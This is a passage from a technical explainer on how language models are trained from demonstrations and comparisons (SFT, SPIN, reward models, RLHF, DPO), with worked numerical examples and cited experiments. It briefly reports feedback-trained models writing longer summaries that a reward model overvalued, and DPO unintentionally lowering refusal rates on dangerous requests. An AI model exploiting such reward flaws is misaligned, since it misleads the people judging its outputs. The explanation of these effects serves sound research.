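| The chosen answer, rephrased by ChatGPT | Rose slightly, then fell |
| An unrelated English sentence | Rose slightly, then fell |
| The chosen answer with its words shuffled | Fell throughout |
| The chosen answer to a different training prompt | Rose throughout, but more slowly |

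Rejected answers resemble the chosen ones because they are ordinary English and often on the right topic, so training at first raises their probability too. This effect fades as the prediction gap closes, and the general downward pressure then lowers their probability. Shuffled words resemble nothing in the training data, so they get no such initial increase. The rise in Hong and colleagues' experiment fits the early part of this pattern and is therefore consistent with the gradient.

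The effect in the last row of the table is more worrying in practice. Training on an answer to one question also made that answer more likely for other questions. Ren and Sutherland offer this as an explanation for some invented facts, where a model reuses a phrase or detail from an unrelated training example.

They also noticed that texts written by ChatGPT strongly affected each other regardless of meaning, probably because they share a style. If similarity depends this heavily on style, a false answer in the right style may gain more from a good demonstration than a true answer in the wrong style. In the blue sky example, D would then gain more than C.

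The doctoral thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) extends this analysis to other training methods. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the formula to over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests. That paper follows only the first token of each answer to keep the calculation manageable.

A model can still learn to favour chosen answers while the probabilities of rejected ones are rising. In the modified example, A's probability rose relative to D's at every step. A rise in both probabilities shows only that training on good answers doesn't reliably suppress bad ones, and that the amount of suppression depends on resemblance and timing, not on how bad the answer is.

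### Comparing a demonstration with the model's own answer

Still, each demonstration implies a comparison, because it is supposed to be better than what the model would have written. Otherwise there would be little point in training on it. A developer can get the other answer in the comparison without collecting more human data, by having the model answer the same prompt.

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) is built on this idea. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, start from a model that has already been through SFT. This "old" model writes an answer y′ to each training prompt, and a new copy of it then trains to favour the demonstration y over y′. The loss for one pair is

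log(1 + exp(−λ × [log(π_new(y) / π_old(y)) − log(π_new(y′) / π_old(y′))]))

where λ is a positive setting. The loss falls when the new model has raised the demonstration's probability, relative to the old model, by more than it has raised that of y′. When training on these pairs ends, the new model becomes the old one, writes fresh answers, and the process repeats.

One of Chen and colleagues' examples is a question about how people in Southampton usually get to work. The demonstration suggests buses, with a caveat that no current data was available. The SFT model instead invented precise figures, including a claim that 55% of commuters drive. After one round of SPIN, the model described the city's transport in general terms and gave no percentages. Here the implied comparison was correct and addressed a serious fault that could not be identified from the demonstration alone.

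In the blue sky example, the old model gives D 40% of the time, so 40% of the pairs would correctly place A above D. Another 20% would place A above C. But 30% would place A above B, even though B is just as good, and the remaining 10% would compare A with itself. A is the preferred answer in every pair, so no pair compares C with D, and repeating the procedure won't produce one.

SPIN also has the same final target as SFT. Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, SPIN stops only when the model's answers have the same distribution as the demonstrations. They acknowledge that this limits how well the method can perform. If A is the only demonstration, B, C and D all end with zero probability.

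Swamy and colleagues prove a closer link for a simpler version of SPIN, in which the loss is the negative of the difference in square brackets and the rejected answers come from the current model. On average, its gradient is exactly the gradient of SFT, because pushing down the model's own samples has no average effect and only the push towards the demonstration remains. For example, D has a probability of 0.40. When the model produces D, the push on D's logit is −0.60. When it produces another answer, which happens 60% of the time, pushing that answer down gives D's logit a push of +0.40. The average is 0.40 × (−0.60) + 0.60 × 0.40 = 0, and the same calculation works for every answer.

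Chen and colleagues avoided the linear loss because it has no lower limit, so training could drive the scores of the model's own answers towards minus infinity. Their logistic loss flattens out once a pair is well separated, and their rejected answers come from the old model for a whole round, so the theorem covers only the first step of each round, apart from its size. At that step the new and old models are identical and all pairs have equal weight, so the average update has the same direction as in SFT, but the two methods diverge afterwards.

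SPIN and extra SFT produce meaningfully different results in some experiments. Chen and colleagues used 50,000 prompts from the UltraChat dialogue collection and a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on it. SPIN raised the model's average score on six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16, while extra epochs of SFT added less than 1%. SPIN also overtook a model trained with DPO on about 62,000 additional comparisons. Chen and colleagues describe the demonstrations as human, but OpenAI's models wrote the UltraChat dialogues. The implied comparison was therefore between a stronger model and a weaker one, which is close to the most favourable case.

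Other teams had less success with the method. When Zeng and colleagues applied it to a similar model, the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, rose from 5.37 to 6.16 after one round, then fell to 3.29 after the second.

The assumption that the demonstration is better also fails for some data. On the Reddit posts, Stiennon and colleagues' raters preferred a large SFT model's summaries to the human ones 43% of the time. If SPIN had used those pairs, it would have labelled the worse summary as the better one in nearly half of them.

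### Learning a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning makes fuller use of the same idea. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns it, whereas the inverse problem starts with good behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, set this up for language models. A reward r, together with the reference model, determines how the model should answer:

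π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

The setting β controls how close the model stays to the reference model. Training searches for the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable under this formula. In practice, it alternates between two steps. One raises the reward for demonstrations and lowers it for the model's current answers, and the other trains the model to earn more reward.

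Li and colleagues consider three answers that start out equally likely, one of which is the demonstration. SFT eventually gives the demonstration all the probability. If the reward has to lie between 0 and some maximum R, their method leaves each of the other two answers with a probability of 1/(2 + exp(R/β)). They present this as an advantage because the model keeps some of what it learned in pretraining.

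It also shows the limit of the method, since the two remaining answers stay tied. In the blue sky example, the answers that nobody demonstrated start out unequal and keep the same ratios. With R/β set to 2, the best reward is R for answer A and 0 for the others, and the probabilities become 0.45 for A, 0.18 for B, 0.12 for C and 0.24 for D. D is still twice as likely as C, as before, because the order of B, C and D comes entirely from the reference model. Without a maximum reward, the reward for A could grow forever, and the model would end up where SFT does.

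As with SFT, this calculation treats each answer separately, but a real reward model can generalise. If the language model's answers to thousands of prompts contain invented facts and the demonstrations don't, the reward model might learn to give invented facts a low score everywhere. The useful test is therefore whether a reward learned from demonstrations can rank unseen pairs of answers.

Training on chosen answers alone can teach a model to favor better answers to some extent, depending on the method. Li and colleagues trained models on only the chosen answers in Anthropic's preference data. On new prompts, the SFT model gave higher probabilities to the rejected answers than to the chosen ones, while two versions of their own method got the order right. Their method also improved the model's average score, but that result calls for some caution because they used the same reward model,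 which was designed to reflect human preferences, to select the 10,000 best demonstrations and to score the outcome.

Zeng and colleagues trained a reward model on UltraChat, always treating the demonstration as preferred and the current model's answer as rejected. They then tested it on RewardBench, a public collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The figures below are the percentages of pairs ranked correctly, where guessing would get about 50%.

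| Source of the ranking | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model they started from | 37.3 | 50.1 | 62.2 | 74.1 | 55.9 |
| SPIN, second round | 22.4 | 52.1 | 52.0 | 29.1 | 38.9 |
| Reward from demonstrations, second round | 79.6 | 62.7 | 48.9 | 87.9 | 69.8 |

The separate reward model ranked answers far better than the SFT model did, so demonstrations contain more information about quality than their format suggests. But on safety, the reward model did no better than guessing and worse than the model it started from, probably because UltraChat's answers and the model's own differed little in safety. SPIN has no separate reward model, and the scores that Zeng and colleagues derived from its probabilities mostly ranked answers worse than chance.

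It is somewhat puzzling that training through a reward model helps at all. The model's own samples contain no new information about what people want, and Swamy and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, training through a reward model gives the same result as training on the data directly. Their explanation is that judging an answer is often simpler than writing one. A simple rule for judging takes fewer examples to learn, and reinforcement learning then only has to search among models that do well by that rule. They tested this mainly on human comparisons of summaries, where a reward model much smaller than the writing model was about as good at picking the best of several summaries as a reward model of the same size as the writing model. They say this explanation held up best in their experiments but is not proven.

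*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a related method that can train without sampling, using a fixed set of demonstrations. It adds a term from inverse reinforcement learning to the usual SFT objective. The paper reports that this preserves more output diversity while maintaining good task performance, and also yields a reward function.

Some of the evidence for learning from demonstrations alone relies indirectly on human comparisons. In a second experiment, on summaries of Reddit posts, Zeng and colleagues took their 10,000 demonstrations from a model already trained with RLHF. Their smaller model's win rate against that model rose from 24% after SFT to 33%, but the demonstrations already reflected human raters' preferences. In *Inverse-RLignment* (2024), which also builds reward models from demonstrations, GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations and was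 also one of the judges.

How a reward model generalises also depends on which differences between answers it learns. Suppose that, across many children's questions, the demonstrations are both friendlier and more accurate than the model's own answers. A reward model that rewards friendliness will rank D, the story about the sea, above C, the technical explanation, and one that rewards accuracy will do the reverse. Both fit the demonstrations equally well, but a single recorded human choice between C and D would favour one of them.

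## How pairwise comparisons teach a ranking

The model itself usually writes the answers being compared, such as C and D. In the classic procedure, it writes several answers to a prompt, raters choose between them, a program fits scores to the choices, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

### Sampling answers and judging them

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues applied this procedure to video games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and took three to five seconds to pick the better attempt. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The researchers relied on choices partly because people can recognise good behaviour they couldn't demonstrate, such as the movements of a robot with many joints and a very non-human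 body.

Judging a text is often easier than writing one, and choosing the better of two texts is easier than scoring each one. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that in early experiments, people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently when asked for an absolute number.

When the answers are sampled from the model, raters see the mistakes it makes and spend no time on mistakes it doesn't make. In the blue sky example, the model gives the false answer D 40% of the time, so 64% of sampled pairs include D at least once. Sampling pairs C with D 16% of the time, which supplies the comparison missing from the demonstrations. However, 30% of the pairs contain the same answer twice, so the effort spent on them is wasted.

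Training removes some of the model's faults and introduces others, so the first batch of comparisons goes out of date. Ziegler and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. In one version they kept collecting comparisons of the current model's summaries, and in the other they used only summaries from the original model. Raters preferred the first version's summaries 71% of the time. On simpler tasks, such as continuing a story in a cheerful tone, the two versions did equally well. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Most of their comparisons used outputs from models that had only been through SFT, and some used outputs from later models.

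Raters can only penalise faults they notice. Someone who believes the story about the sea will choose D, because it is short and clear. Ziegler and colleagues trained summarisation models that ended up mostly copying whole sentences from the source, and they suspect that some raters used copying as a quick check for accuracy.

### Turning choices into scores

A set of choices is a list of wins and losses, much like a season of chess results. The Bradley–Terry model converts it into one score per answer. It assumes that the probability of a rater preferring y₁ to y₂ is

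P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where r is the score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Christiano and colleagues compare these scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

Suppose the true scores in the blue sky example are 2 for A, 2 for B, 1 for C and −1 for D. A then beats B 50% of the time, C 73% of the time and D 95% of the time, and C beats D 88% of the time. Adding 10 to every score would not change these percentages, because they depend only on the differences between scores. Developers therefore choose an arbitrary baseline, such as an average score of zero.

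The model also predicts the results of comparisons that nobody made. If raters have compared A with C and C with D, the score gaps of 1 and 2 add up to 3, so the model predicts that A would beat D 95% of the time. This relies on the strong assumptions that people's choices are consistent with a single scale and that the same scores apply to everybody.

With real prompts, a program can't keep a separate score for each possible text, so a neural network, the reward model, computes the score from the prompt and the answer. It usually starts as a copy of the SFT model with an added final layer that outputs a single number. For each comparison, its training loss is

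−log σ(r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, rejected answer))

When a rater chose C over D, this loss is 0.13 if the reward model scores C two points above D, 0.69 if it scores them equally, and 2.13 if it scores D two points above C. Reversing the two-point gap therefore makes the loss more than sixteen times as large, whereas the cross-entropy loss on demonstrations was the same for a model that favoured C and one that favoured D.

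Each record raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other's, in proportion to the probability that the reward model gave to the opposite choice. If 88 raters choose C and 12 choose D, these pushes cancel out when C is about two points ahead. If all the raters agree, only the network's limits and the length of training keep the gap from growing, so a single comparison teaches the model which answer ranks higher but not by how much.

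Christiano and colleagues also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, because people occasionally press the wrong button even when the choice is obvious. This assumption lowers A's predicted win rate over D from 95% to 91% and reduces how much a single absurd choice distorts the scores.

### Training the model to earn higher scores

The last step of RLHF uses the reward model to change the language model. Its objective is to

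maximize the average of r(x, y) − β × log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over answers y that the model π writes

The first term is the score, and the second penalizes making an answer more likely than it was under the reference model. The average of this penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution has moved from another. A larger β makes the penalty stricter.

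Ziegler and colleagues use the penalty to keep the model's answers varied and close to the kind of text on which the raters' choices are informative. In their style tasks, the penalty also helped define a good answer, because the raters judged only the style, and staying close to the original model kept the text coherent.

The best possible model under this objective has the same form as in inverse reinforcement learning:

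π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving the formula for r and substituting the result into the objective gives β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. That divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical, so π* is the solution.

With β = 1, the blue sky example works out as follows.

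| Answer | Reference probability | Score | exp(score) | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (the demonstration) | 0.10 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| B (equally good) | 0.30 | 2 | 7.39 | 2.22 | 0.61 |
| C (too technical) | 0.20 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| D (false) | 0.40 | −1 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.04 |

B's probability doubles, whereas it fell when the model trained on A alone. A and B have equal scores, so they keep their original ratio of one to three. C was half as likely as D and is now almost four times as likely. The average score is 1.73 and the penalty is 0.44, which leaves 1.29. A model that always gave B would get the full 2 points but incur a penalty of 1.20, leaving 0.80. Halving β to 0.5 would raise the combined share of A and B from 81% to 93%.

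Nobody can compute this table for a real model, because Z(x) sums over more texts than any computer could list. RLHF approaches the solution by trial and error, using a reinforcement learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO). Ziegler and colleagues sampled two million answers for each run.

### Training on comparisons directly

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around the trial and error. They take the solution above and solve it for the score:

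r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Any model is thus the best possible model for some set of scores, and this formula recovers them. Z(x) is still impossible to compute, but it is the same for every answer to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between scores. When one score is subtracted from another, Z(x) cancels. Putting the remaining terms into the reward-model loss gives the loss for DPO:

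−log σ(β log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

Here y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. The table can serve as a check. A's probability went from 0.10 to 0.20, a log ratio of 0.71, and D's went from 0.40 to 0.04, a log ratio of −2.29. The difference is 3, exactly the gap between their scores.

The loss has the same form as SPIN's, except that the better answer is the one chosen in a recorded comparison. Training requires no sampling. Each update raises the log probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a larger weight when the model's implied scores put the pair in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues report that without this weight the model can degenerate.

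Unlike an SFT step, a DPO step on the record "A over D" changes only the logits of A and D. With β and the step size both set to one, A's logit rises by 0.50 and D's falls by 0.50. The probabilities become 0.18 for A, 0.33 for B, 0.22 for C and 0.27 for D. B rises from 0.30 to 0.33, whereas the first SFT step reduced it to 0.25. A DPO step on "C over D" would lower D from 0.40 to 0.25, but it would also raise C to 0.34, above both of the good answers. Only comparisons between C and those answers can correct this ranking.

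The derivation assumes that the reference model wrote the answers in the dataset, but many developers use public collections of answers written by other models. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues suggest first running SFT on the preferred answers, so that the reference model at least resembles the source of the data.

### Ranking more than two answers

Reading a long prompt takes time, and a rater who has read it can judge more than two answers. Ziegler and colleagues showed four at once and asked for the best. Their loss extends the Bradley–Terry formula to four options:

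−log [exp(r(x, chosen answer)) / the sum of exp(r(x, y)) over all four answers]

If the rater picks A in the blue sky example, the record shows that the rater prefers A to B, C and D. Like a demonstration, it doesn't show whether C is better than D.

Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank several answers to each prompt. A complete ranking of K answers provides a comparison for every pair, which makes K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, or 6 for four answers and 36 for nine. Training can treat each of them as an ordinary comparison, preferably averaging the loss within each prompt so that a prompt with nine answers doesn't count 36 times as much as one with two.

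These pairs are not independent evidence. A rater can sort four answers with at most five comparisons, and the sixth result follows from the others. If the rater misjudges one answer, several pairs will be wrong at once.

The Plackett–Luce model, which generalises Bradley–Terry, gives the probability of a whole ranking. It treats the ranking as a series of choices, first of the best answer, then of the best of those left, and so on. With the scores above, the probability of ranking A first, C second and D third is 0.71 × 0.88, or about 62%. Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO works with this model too.

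### More prompts or more answers per prompt

A developer who can pay for only a limited number of judgements has to decide how to allocate them. Song, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, compared three ways of allocating the same budget of 48,000 labelled answers. They trained two models on each resulting dataset, using a loss based on the whole ranking plus an SFT term, and scored the results with a separate reward model.

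| Prompts | Answers per prompt | Pairs in total | Score, OPT-1.3B | Score, LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,000 | 2 | 24,000 | 53.8 | 55.2 |
| 16,000 | 3 | 48,000 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| 12,000 | 4 | 72,000 | 55.3 | 57.5 |

Fewer prompts with more answers did better for both models, and also when GPT-4 was the judge. The budget is measured in answers, however, and the last dataset contains three times as many pairs as the first. If a rater's effort grows with the number of pairs, the comparison isn't quite fair. But other runs suggest that the advantage remains even with fewer pairs. Training on 3,000 prompts with four answers each (18,000 pairs) gave scores of 54.2 and 55.4, slightly above those for 24,000 prompts with two answers each.

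The experiment doesn't measure how well people rank four answers, because a reward model produced the rankings. Some of the gain must also come from having a better top answer, since the best of four tends to be better than the best of two. Plain SFT on the top-ranked answer ignores the rest of the ranking, yet it also improved, from 52.6 to 55.1 for the smaller model.

Extra answers per prompt seem to help less in test data. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) examined how well a reward model's accuracy on a test set predicts its usefulness. With the number of simulated comparisons held fixed, more answers per prompt helped when the reward model was used to pick the best of several samples, but the benefit soon levelled off. More answers made little difference when the model was used to guide PPO.

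Human judgements cost more than generated answers, so another option is to generate many answers and ask people to compare only a few pairs. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) prove in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* that, under certain assumptions, the shortfall of a DPO model shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of labelled pairs. The shortfall is also proportional to a factor that depends on which pairs the developer chose. This factor is large when the pairs leave uncertain the score differences that matter most to the final model. In one test, GPT-2 Large wrote eight continuations for each of 175 unfinished film reviews, and the method chose one pair per review. The resulting model wrote more positive reviews than one trained on arbitrary pairs, at the same distance from the reference model.

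A common shortcut is to generate N answers, keep the best, and pair it with a random one from the rest. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that a larger N widens the gaps between the scores a reward model learns, which makes the order easier to get right from little data, but also concentrates the comparisons on the top answers. In the blue sky example, C is compared with D only if neither A nor B is sampled. With N = 2 this happens 16% of the time, but with N = 8 the chance is below 2%, so the dataset would contain almost no information about how the two worse answers rank.

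On UltraFeedback prompts, Pukdee and colleagues found that 2,048 pairs with N = 16 trained as accurate a reward model as 8,192 pairs with N = 2. They recommend a large N when labels are scarce. Their count treats each finished pair as one label, which favours the large N. A person picking the best of 16 answers by knockout would need 15 comparisons per prompt, or about 31,000 in all, nearly four times the 8,192 needed with N = 2. In this experiment a reward model did the judging, so no person had to make those comparisons.

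How much a comparison teaches the reward model also depends on how close the two answers are in quality. A rater will choose A over D almost every time, so recording that choice adds little if the model already predicts it. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found it better to label pairs with similar predicted scores and to spend more of the labeling budget in early rounds. Its experiments used simulated annotators and did not account for the extra time people need to decide between close answers.

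If all answers to a prompt are too similar, raters can compare answers to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulated this with a reward model as the annotator, and such comparisons significantly improved the reward models trained on them. The advantage faded when answers to the same prompt were varied. DPO cannot use cross-prompt comparisons directly, because the normalizing term Z(x) differs between prompts and no longer cancels.

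### How DPO can make both answers less likely

The cancellation that makes DPO simple also removes information. For the record "A over D", the loss depends only on how the ratio of A's probability to D's compares with the same ratio in the reference model. The RLHF solution gives A 0.20 and D 0.04, a ratio of five to one. A model that gives A 0.02 and D 0.004 has the same loss on this record, although A is only a fifth as likely as before training. The remaining 97.6% could go to B, C or a text that nobody has judged.

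In practice, the average log probability of preferred answers can fall even as the loss improves. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They consider it benign if the lost probability goes to answers that are just as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

DPO can make the preferred answer less likely because the model's answers share parameters. If training adjusted each answer separately, a DPO step would always make the preferred answer more likely. Razin and colleagues tested the simplest case, in which a model answers a yes-or-no question with one token and trains on a single pair. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" became much more likely.

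Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make "No" less likely and "Yes" more likely, as a toy calculation shows. Suppose the model represents each word by a number for how positive it is, with −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +1 for "Yes". The difference between "No" and "Never" is +1, so training moves the model in the positive direction. If one step changes each word's logit by that word's number, the logit falls by 2 for "Never", falls by 1 for "No" and rises by 1 for "Yes". "No" becomes more likely relative to "Never", as intended. But if the starting probabilities were 0.85 for "No", 0.05 for "Never" and 0.10 for "Yes", the probability of "No" drops to 0.53 and that of "Yes" rises to 0.46.

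Real models use thousands of numbers per word, but the theory that Razin and colleagues derive has the same structure. What the two answers have in common largely cancels, and the model moves along whatever distinguishes them. For longer answers, their measure of risk is

CHES = h_w · h_l − h_w · h_w

where h_w and h_l are the sums of the model's internal representations at each position of the preferred and the rejected answer, and the dot is a product that is large when two representations point the same way. On UltraFeedback, they trained models on five groups of 512 pairs with increasing CHES scores, and the preferred answers lost more probability in each successive group. Counting the edits needed to turn one answer into the other, as earlier work had suggested, predicted nothing.

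*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) suggests that displacement may instead come from spillover between the many pairs in a large dataset. In its experiments, one training step on one pair had the intended effect, but it also raised the probability of answers similar in meaning to the preferred one. Razin and colleagues' single-pair results show that displacement can occur without a large dataset, although their theory also implies that further pairs can worsen it.

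Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, find a cause in the objective. They prove that DPO's loss also follows from a weaker version of the RLHF objective, in which the penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. Under that version, if some answer outside the dataset scores at least as high as those in it, the best model gives every answer in the dataset at most 1/e, or 37%, of its reference probability. Suppose the dataset for the blue sky prompt contained only A and D. Because B scores as high as A, A's probability would end at 0.037 or less, even though A won its comparison.

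They also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on comparisons of Reddit summaries for four epochs. Of the preferred summaries that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.63% became even less likely in each of the next three. GPT-4 preferred the fine-tuned model's summaries to the original model's 52% of the time after one epoch, but only 35% after four.

The harm depends on which answers gain the lost probability. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that it can go to a bad answer that was already likely. Even with separate logits, a step on "A over C" raises D's probability from 0.40 to 0.41 only because C has become less likely. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that earlier studies found DPO tended to worsen performance in mathematics and reasoning, where only a few answers are correct and probability taken from them is likely to go to a wrong one.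 In open-ended conversation, many other answers may be just as good. *AIPO* (2024) describes a variant of DPO whose results improved even as the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected answers fell.

In their most serious example, Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models that already refused most dangerous requests refuse more, using refusals as the preferred answers. Instead, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. For more than 70% of the requests, both sampled answers had been refusals. Training the models to prefer one refusal to another made all refusals less likely, just as training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" had made "Yes" more likely.

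### Adding a demonstration loss and other repairs

The most common repair brings the SFT loss back. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, train on

DPO loss − α × log π(y_w | x) / (length of y_w)

so the preferred answer also serves as a demonstration. As Lambert explains, the added term keeps it likely in absolute terms and not only relative to the rejected one. Pang and colleagues had Llama-2-70B-chat write 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 school mathematics problems, then paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. After one round, the model solved 73.1% of the test problems with the extra term and 61.8% without it, on the same pairs. Running SFT first and plain DPO afterwards gave only 60.3%, so the two losses had to act together.

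Like any SFT loss, however, the extra term pushes B down whenever A is the winner.

ORPO, the method that Hong and colleagues proposed after seeing rejected answers rise during SFT, does without a reference model altogether. Its loss is

SFT loss on y_w − λ × log σ(log[odds(y_w | x) / odds(y_l | x)])

The odds of an answer are p/(1 − p), where p is the typical probability of its tokens (their geometric mean). If p is 0.5 for the preferred answer and 0.2 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 0.25, and the second part of the loss is 0.22 times λ. The SFT part teaches the model to write the preferred answer, and the second part penalises the rejected one. Razin and colleagues don't analyse ORPO and leave open whether displacement occurs with it.

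Other fixes change how DPO penalises movement away from the reference model. DPOP adds a penalty only when the preferred answer falls below its reference probability, though *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that it shares DPO's underlying problem. SquaredPO, from Pipano and colleagues, multiplies β for each answer by π_ref/π. If the preferred answer drops to half its reference probability, its β doubles, which strengthens the pull back towards the reference model. In their Reddit experiment, only 4.21% of the preferred summaries whose probability fell in the first epoch kept falling. The win rate against the starting model stayed at about 51% through all four epochs, so SquaredPO prevented the damage from long training but hardly improved on the starting model.

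Developers can also keep the loss unchanged and remove the pairs that cause the problem. In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, adding an SFT term stopped the fall in refusal rates, but training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised them further. This filtering conflicts with the advice to prioritize labeling close pairs, since answers with similar quality scores are often similar texts. It also discards most of the data. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept.

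## Experiments that set demonstrations against comparisons

A developer could measure what comparisons add by paying one group of people to write answers and another to compare answers for the same number of hours, then training a copy of the same model on each set of data. In the two best-known early experiments, both from OpenAI, researchers instead trained a model on demonstrations, trained a copy of it further on comparisons, and had people judge the results.

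### Summaries of Reddit posts

Stiennon and colleagues filtered their Reddit data down to 123,169 posts, each with the poster's own summary of 24 to 48 tokens, and fine-tuned models with up to 13 billion parameters on them. They then collected 64,832 comparisons from raters they had hired and trained. The pairs included the posters' own summaries, samples from SFT models, and samples from models already trained on earlier comparisons. They used RLHF on these comparisons to train two models, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters.

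In the main test, raters chose between a model's summary and the poster's. They preferred the smaller feedback model's summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The test did not compare the two models directly, but if the Bradley–Terry model holds, these figures imply that raters would prefer the feedback model's summaries to the supervised model's about 67% of the time.

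The larger feedback model did better still. Raters gave 45% of its summaries the top mark on a seven-point scale, compared with 20% for a supervised model of the same size and 23% for the posters' own summaries. It improved most on coverage, or how much of the post's important information the summary included.

The feedback models had learned to write longer summaries, which can cover more of a post. To estimate how much of their success came from length, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted each choice from which models had written the summaries and the ratio of the summaries' lengths. They then set the lengths equal in this model to calculate length-controlled win rates. With this control, the feedback models' win rates against the posters' summaries fell by about 5 points, which still left the larger model at about 65%. Length explained about a third of the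 gap between the feedback and supervised models with 6.7 billion parameters.

The correction for length is approximate, because a longer summary may win on the extra facts it contains, and removing the effect of length then removes some real quality too. But the reward model did overvalue length. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model preferred the improved version less than two thirds of the time, while other people preferred it about 76% of the time.

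The gain from training on comparisons also carried over to news articles, which neither Reddit model had trained on. On the seven-point scale, the supervised Reddit model averaged 4.41 and the feedback model 5.25. A model of the same size fine-tuned on news summaries scored 5.40, but its summaries averaged 300 characters, compared with 175 for the feedback model.

### Using the supervised model as a judge

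Stiennon and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to tell good summaries from bad ones without any comparisons. If it can, the probability it gives to each summary should predict which one raters choose. They checked this on pairs of summaries written by the same model. The figures below are the percentages of pairs on which each method agreed with an individual rater, where guessing would get 50%.

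| Model that wrote both summaries | Probability under the 6.7B supervised model | 6.7B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3B supervised | 61.9 | 70.8 |
| 6.7B supervised | 54.3 | 69.7 |
| 6.7B feedback | 47.3 | 62.3 |

The supervised model's probabilities helped somewhat in ranking a weaker model's summaries, helped little in ranking its own, and did not help in ranking the feedback model's. A larger supervised model did not reliably rank summaries better than a smaller one.

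Length complicates this result too. Every additional token lowers the probability of a text, so ranking summaries by total probability tends to favour the shorter one. In this experiment, that method picked the longer summary in only 26% to 30% of pairs, although raters slightly favoured longer ones. Averaging the log probability over tokens might have worked better. The reward model also started as a copy of the supervised model, so the supervised model had already learned features that are useful for judging summaries. The experiment therefore shows that raw probability ranks summaries poorly, but not that demonstrations teach nothing about quality.

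### InstructGPT and its supervised baseline

Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to requests that customers sent to OpenAI's models, such as to write stories, brainstorm or answer questions. About 40 contractors supplied the human data, including demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts.

The most quoted result is that raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The largest InstructGPT beat GPT-3 in 85% of direct comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. But GPT-3 had only been pretrained, so these figures combine the benefits of training on demonstrations and comparisons.

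A better baseline for testing what comparisons add is the 175-billion-parameter model that Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned only on demonstrations. InstructGPT beat it 73.4% of the time (±2 points). The supervised model had been a clear improvement on GPT-3 prompted with worked examples, so both stages of training helped.

The choice of baseline probably narrowed the gap, if anything. Ouyang and colleagues trained the supervised model for 16 epochs and used the reward model's scores to pick the best version, so this baseline had already benefited a little from comparisons. Its loss on held-out demonstrations got worse after the first epoch, while the reward model's scores and people's ratings kept improving, so the team would have picked a worse model if they had chosen by loss.

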